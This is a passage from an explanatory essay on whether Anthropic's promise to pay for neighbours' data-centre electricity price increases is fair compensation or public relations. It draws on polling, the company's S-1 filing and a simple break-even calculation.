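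*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning could strengthen opposition, because it gives the 14 per cent of opponents in Gallup's survey who objected to AI itself a reason to refuse a data centre however much Anthropic pays.

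Anthropic has a lot to lose if communities refuse data centres. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more computing.

### A fair payment or public relations

The promise is justified even if it wins nobody over. If a data centre raises a family's bill, the family loses money through no choice of its own, and a company that repays it rights a real wrong. Klaus and MacCarthy doubt that settling the question of bills would turn opponents into supporters, but they still call the question a crucial part of the controversy. Settling it would also let local officials concentrate on problems they can control, such as noise and water.

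President Trump himself described the White House pledge as "PR help", and Boak reported in July that it had done little to comfort voters. Trump has also accused communities that refuse data centres of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*.

The commercial motive is easy to see in numbers. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt site would earn Anthropic a profit of $5 billion a year, and that half of all contested projects fail. Without the promise, the expected profit is $2.5 billion. With it, Anthropic would owe $365 million a year if the site opened, leaving $4.635 billion:

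*chance of approval needed to break even = $2.5 billion ÷ $4.635 billion = about 54 per cent*

The promise would pay for itself if it raised the chance of approval from 50 to 54 per cent. Anthropic could therefore have good business reasons to make the promise even if it persuaded few people. Officials are often divided, and a small change in opinion could decide a close vote.

The money is worth the same to the household that receives it even if the motive is selfish, but that motive weakens once the site is open. Anthropic would then earn the $5 billion whether or not it paid the $365 million, and by not paying it would risk only its reputation and its chances of approval elsewhere.

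The promise also gives neighbours little reason to want a data centre, since at best it leaves them no worse off on their bills. In Gallup's survey, two-thirds of those in favour of a local data centre cited economic benefits, including 55 per cent who mentioned jobs. A campus that employs a few hundred people can offer some of those benefits, but in Texas the public money going to data centres is in dispute. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers".

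No American data-centre project is known to have won approval, or escaped cancellation, because a company promised to cover other people's electricity price increases. Relae's figures show whether officials or developers ended a project, but not what the developer had offered. Some promises may have helped in private negotiations, especially where a utility or county turned them into a contract. Comparing similar towns where developers did and did not make a binding offer before the vote would provide the clearest evidence.
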